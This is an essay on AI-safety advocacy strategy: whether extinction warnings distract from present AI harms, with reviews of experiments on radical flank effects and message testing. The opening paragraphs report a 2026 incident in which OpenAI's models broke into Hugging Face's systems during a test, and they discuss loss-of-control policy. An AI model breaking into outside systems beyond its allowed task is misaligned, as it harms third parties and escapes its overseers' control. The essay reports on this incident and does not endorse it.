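ControlAI had nearly all of its 125 signatures before the events that made AI agents front-page news, so those events cannot explain its early success. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Within days more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter mentioned only a risk of progress beyond human understanding or control, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought that leaving the full danger unnamed had helped to gather so many names. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and senior people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions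 following OpenAI’s model going rogue*.

On 9 September researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* reports that his post had more than 170 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Dario Amodei then called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman and Musk said they agreed. Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, which they defined partly by its ability to "destroy or disempower humanity" (Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). According to a Turkish news report, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*,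 ControlAI had advised on the bill, and neither it nor Sobel's was likely to pass.

Many policymakers, including some who want little regulation, now accept that AI agents can already escape their makers' control and do damage. In July Republicans and Democrats together introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make companies keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems. The act is far narrower than MIRI's similarly named off-switch, which was meant to let governments stop the whole field. In October a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, ordered a report on AI's risks that covers control of the models as well as cyberattacks and biology (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By the definition used here, loss of control in this limited sense has become a mainstream issue, at least among policymakers.

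The other belief is that superintelligence could kill everyone. Newspapers and parliaments now routinely discuss it, and two legislatures have had bills about it, but both governments reject the remedy. President Trump had floated further controls in July, but in September he called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". He told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The 170 million views don't show that the public agrees with Coxon, since people also look at posts they find ridiculous. Hashim and Irwin report that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money before the November elections, while their best-funded opponent had raised nothing in the previous quarter. Those donations show the views of some donors, but the electorate Hashim and Irwin describe wants AI regulated, which is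 a much broader wish than preventing extinction.

People disagreed even about what the July incident showed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which works mainly on the power of technology companies, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argues in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that OpenAI's models had pursued a task OpenAI gave them, with tools OpenAI supplied and a badly designed measure of success. In her view, the incident was a company's security failure, so she could support strict rules for such tests without accepting anything in MIRI's book.

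When ControlAI began briefing legislators, it had to persuade them that the danger from superintelligence was worth discussing. It now also has to explain why they should not accept a milder proposal from the AI companies. On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards before each further step (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In September, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had already rejected the companies' calls for pacing. He argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that a slower approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat, and promised that a ban would not affect other AI.

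## Experiments on whether the two messages help or hurt each other

Warnings about extinction may draw attention away from present harms, or they may make people worry more about AI in general. A group that issues such warnings may make a separate, more moderate group look sensible by comparison, or it may damage that group's reputation. Researchers have tested versions of both kinds of effect on the public, although most of the evidence on how one group affects another comes from climate and animal campaigns.

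### Extinction headlines and worry about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

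Three of the four groups read five news headlines with their opening lines: one group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the three sets would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

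If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, those who read them should have rated these harms lower than the group that read nothing. The table shows the differences between the two groups.

| What participants rated | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
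| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would pass the usual statistical test by luck, so they applied a stricter test that allows for this. Only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 in the second passed it. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of existential harm, and perhaps of present harm too. All groups in the June study still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

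The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly failed the stricter test and did not recur in June. Judging by the published figures, the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so British readers may have reacted differently.

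The experiments therefore make a large distraction effect unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. Even the effect of extinction headlines on worry about extinction, measured on a ten-point scale, failed the stricter test. The questionnaire also reminded everyone of present harms by asking about them, and someone who reads a front page about extinction instead of one about biased software gets no such reminder.

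Ratings may also be a poor guide to what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on various subjects. The chatbots changed attitudes and got people to sign real petitions and give money, but the researchers found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. People who read headlines may respond differently from people who talk to a chatbot, but the result is a reason for caution about any test that measures only opinions.

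### Budgets and legislators' time

Someone answering a survey can worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. But a legislative committee with time for ten hearings on AI can add one on extinction only by dropping another or taking time from a different subject. Its members could therefore hold fewer hearings on biased software even if they were as worried about it as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

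To find out, researchers would need records of hearings, staff time and grants. They would also have to separate the effect of extinction warnings from the effect of AI's sudden prominence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that extinction warnings brought more hype and investment, because the success of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the warnings.

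In late 2023, an AI governance researcher attempted a rough test in a post on an effective altruism forum. The researcher, who was closer to the safety camp than the ethics camp, looked at what had happened to work on present harms since AI extinction risk became a major news story that spring.

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. At the British summit in November, however, three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to extinction.
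- **Searches.** Google searches for most people and organisations in AI ethics held steady or rose. In a statistical model, greater interest in extinction went with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and with fewer for copyright.
- **Followers.** Prominent AI ethics researchers gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- **Grants.** The Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly average from $114,000 to about $443,000.

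The researcher concluded that extinction had probably not crowded out present harms so far, but admitted that each piece of evidence was weak. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have begun planning this one before the spring. The search model assumes that no hidden cause affected interest in both subjects, which is hard to believe. Emily Bender, for example, publicly attacked the pause letter, so the same news stories could have led people to look up both her and extinction. More searches for her name would not mean anyone was paying more attention to biased software.

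Researchers have measured institutions' attention more directly in other fields. Commons Library's *The impacts of climate activism* describes a study of Insulate Britain, a group that blocked British motorways in 2021. Mentions of home insulation in Parliament and the media rose significantly after the protests. A similar count of hearings and parliamentary questions on biased software, before and after spring 2023, would be better evidence than the number of people who follow critics of that software.

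### Extreme tactics and extreme aims

The "radical flank effect" is the help or harm that extreme groups do to moderate ones. The term comes from Herbert Haines's 1984 study of the American civil rights movement, according to Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest. Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate Black organisations as more radical ones became active. It is hard to separate cause from effect in historical evidence like this, since a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning the public's attention.

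*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments that avoided this problem, one on animal rights with 1,116 Americans and one on climate with 1,656. Each participant read about two invented groups. The first group's aims and tactics varied between participants, while the second group was moderate and described the same way to everyone.

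In the climate experiment, the moderate version of the first group wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, and the extreme version wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, while the extreme ones included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. The table gives average support for the second, moderate group.

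| Description of the first group | Animal rights (1–7) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, extreme tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Extreme aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Extreme aims, extreme tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

When the first group used extreme tactics, support for the moderate group rose on average by 0.24 points in the animal experiment and 3.8 points in the climate one. Participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. The first group's aims made no significant difference to support in either experiment, though in the animal experiment extreme aims made participants identify with the moderate group slightly more.

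MIRI belongs in the third row because it demands a worldwide halt but pursues it through books and briefings. These results give little reason to expect that its demand will increase support for moderate groups, and the demand may reduce support for MIRI itself. In the animal experiment, average support for the first group was 4.46 when its aims were moderate and 2.53 when they were extreme.

Simpson and colleagues expect the effect to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the moderate and extreme groups are really one organisation or close allies, but they did not test this. If they are right, two organisations with the same directors are poorly placed to benefit from the effect. The experiments also made a positive result more likely, because participants read about the second group soon after the first, when the contrast was fresh.

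### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in a real campaign. In November 2022 the protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again in the two weeks after.

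Social Change Lab, which carried out the research, reported that support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. This support tended to rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most. Support for climate policies also rose between the two surveys, but it did not rise more among people whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown. The link was slightly negative, though too weak to distinguish from chance.

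The rise of 2.6 percentage points is not all due to the protest. The UN climate conference COP27 took place during the same two weeks, and there was no comparison group that neither event could have reached. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the protest's share. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support. This estimate holds only if awareness caused the support, but people who were becoming more interested in the climate might have noticed both groups.

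Other research on disruptive climate protest finds little harm to the wider cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 Britons, in which extreme tactics put people off the protesters but not the movement. The University of Copenhagen (2025) reports an experiment by the political scientist Clara Vandeweerdt in which reading about a disruptive protest did not change people's concern about the climate or their willingness to act. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's Net Zero policies, but calls the group's effect on support for the climate movement "more ambiguous".

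### A group with an extreme prediction

Nearly all of these results concern extreme conduct, so they apply poorly to organisations that warn of extinction. Many people find ControlAI and MIRI extreme because of what they predict, which is not quite the same as having an extreme aim. A person can admire the wish to end all meat-eating and still think it goes too far, but someone who hears that AI will kill everyone has to decide whether it is true. If they decide it is absurd, they may also distrust a moderate group that relies on some of the same arguments. If events seem to confirm it, they may trust that group more.

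The effect also requires the public to see the two groups as part of the same movement. Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth clearly both work on the climate. But people may see a campaign against biased hiring software as part of the civil rights movement, and if so, a prediction of extinction might neither help nor hurt it. Simpson and colleagues think the effect may reach neighbouring movements, but they have not tested that either.

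### Tests of appeals about AI

Campaigners have compared messages about AI more directly than academics have, and they mostly report that messages about extinction do badly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children were the strongest subjects and existential risk was the weakest. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, which are campaign and advocacy bodies.

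A larger test came from Social Change Lab in March 2026. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants campaigners to start with present harms, gives the lab's index scores as 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab rescaled the results, so the scores probably show the order of the subjects better than the size of the gaps. The test is more informative than one that only asked for opinions, because participants could sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did.

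The essay adds that about 300 people came to a protest against extinction risk in London, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. This is a poor comparison, because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest can take a day.

None of this contradicts Hoes and Gilardi, because people can take extinction more seriously after reading about it and still be more willing to act on a harm they can picture. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, though agreeing with a pollster takes less effort than campaigning.

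Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) comes closest to testing a combined appeal. It describes dial tests in which American conservatives turned a dial as they listened to show how much they liked each part of a message. After hearing about present problems and then future risks, the participants were "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation. The researchers had not expected to need a real example of harm to make catastrophe plausible, but they added the Hugging Face attack in the second round and said it "made a real difference".

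That is encouraging for a dual-purpose organisation, but the same round also included an acknowledgement that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have helped as much as the attack did. To measure the value of combining the messages, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear about present harms, extinction or both.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested whether people believe the same message more when it comes from one organisation or from two. The argument that talking about extinction makes a group less credible on ordinary issues is therefore still a guess when applied to founders' choice between one organisation and two. Nor has anyone tested how learning that two apparently independent groups have the same founders affects people's trust.

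Such an experiment would not be difficult. Everyone could read the same advice on hiring software, and researchers could vary at random what they learn about its source:

1. The group works only on present harms.
2. The group also warns about extinction, on the same website.
3. A separate group gives the warning, and readers learn of no connection.
4. A separate group gives the warning, and a plain notice says that the two have the same founders.
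5. A separate group gives the warning, and a news report reveals the connection that both had left out.

Participants would then rate how much they trusted the advice. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much trust separation gains, and the fourth and fifth would show how much of that gain remains after disclosure or exposure.

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

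*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*²/*δ*²,

where *σ* is the spread of the ratings and *δ* is the smallest difference worth finding. The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual 5% test. With a spread of 28 points on a 100-point scale, about what Simpson and colleagues found, and a difference of 4 points, *n* is about 770. Five groups would need about 3,850 people, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited in June 2024 alone.

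Members of the public are easier to recruit for experiments than the officials and donors whose trust the founders need. But an organisation that already writes to hundreds of legislators, as ControlAI does, could randomly send each legislator one of two truthful versions of its letter. One version would cover only present harms, and the other would also cover extinction. The organisation could then count how many legislators in each group agreed to a meeting.
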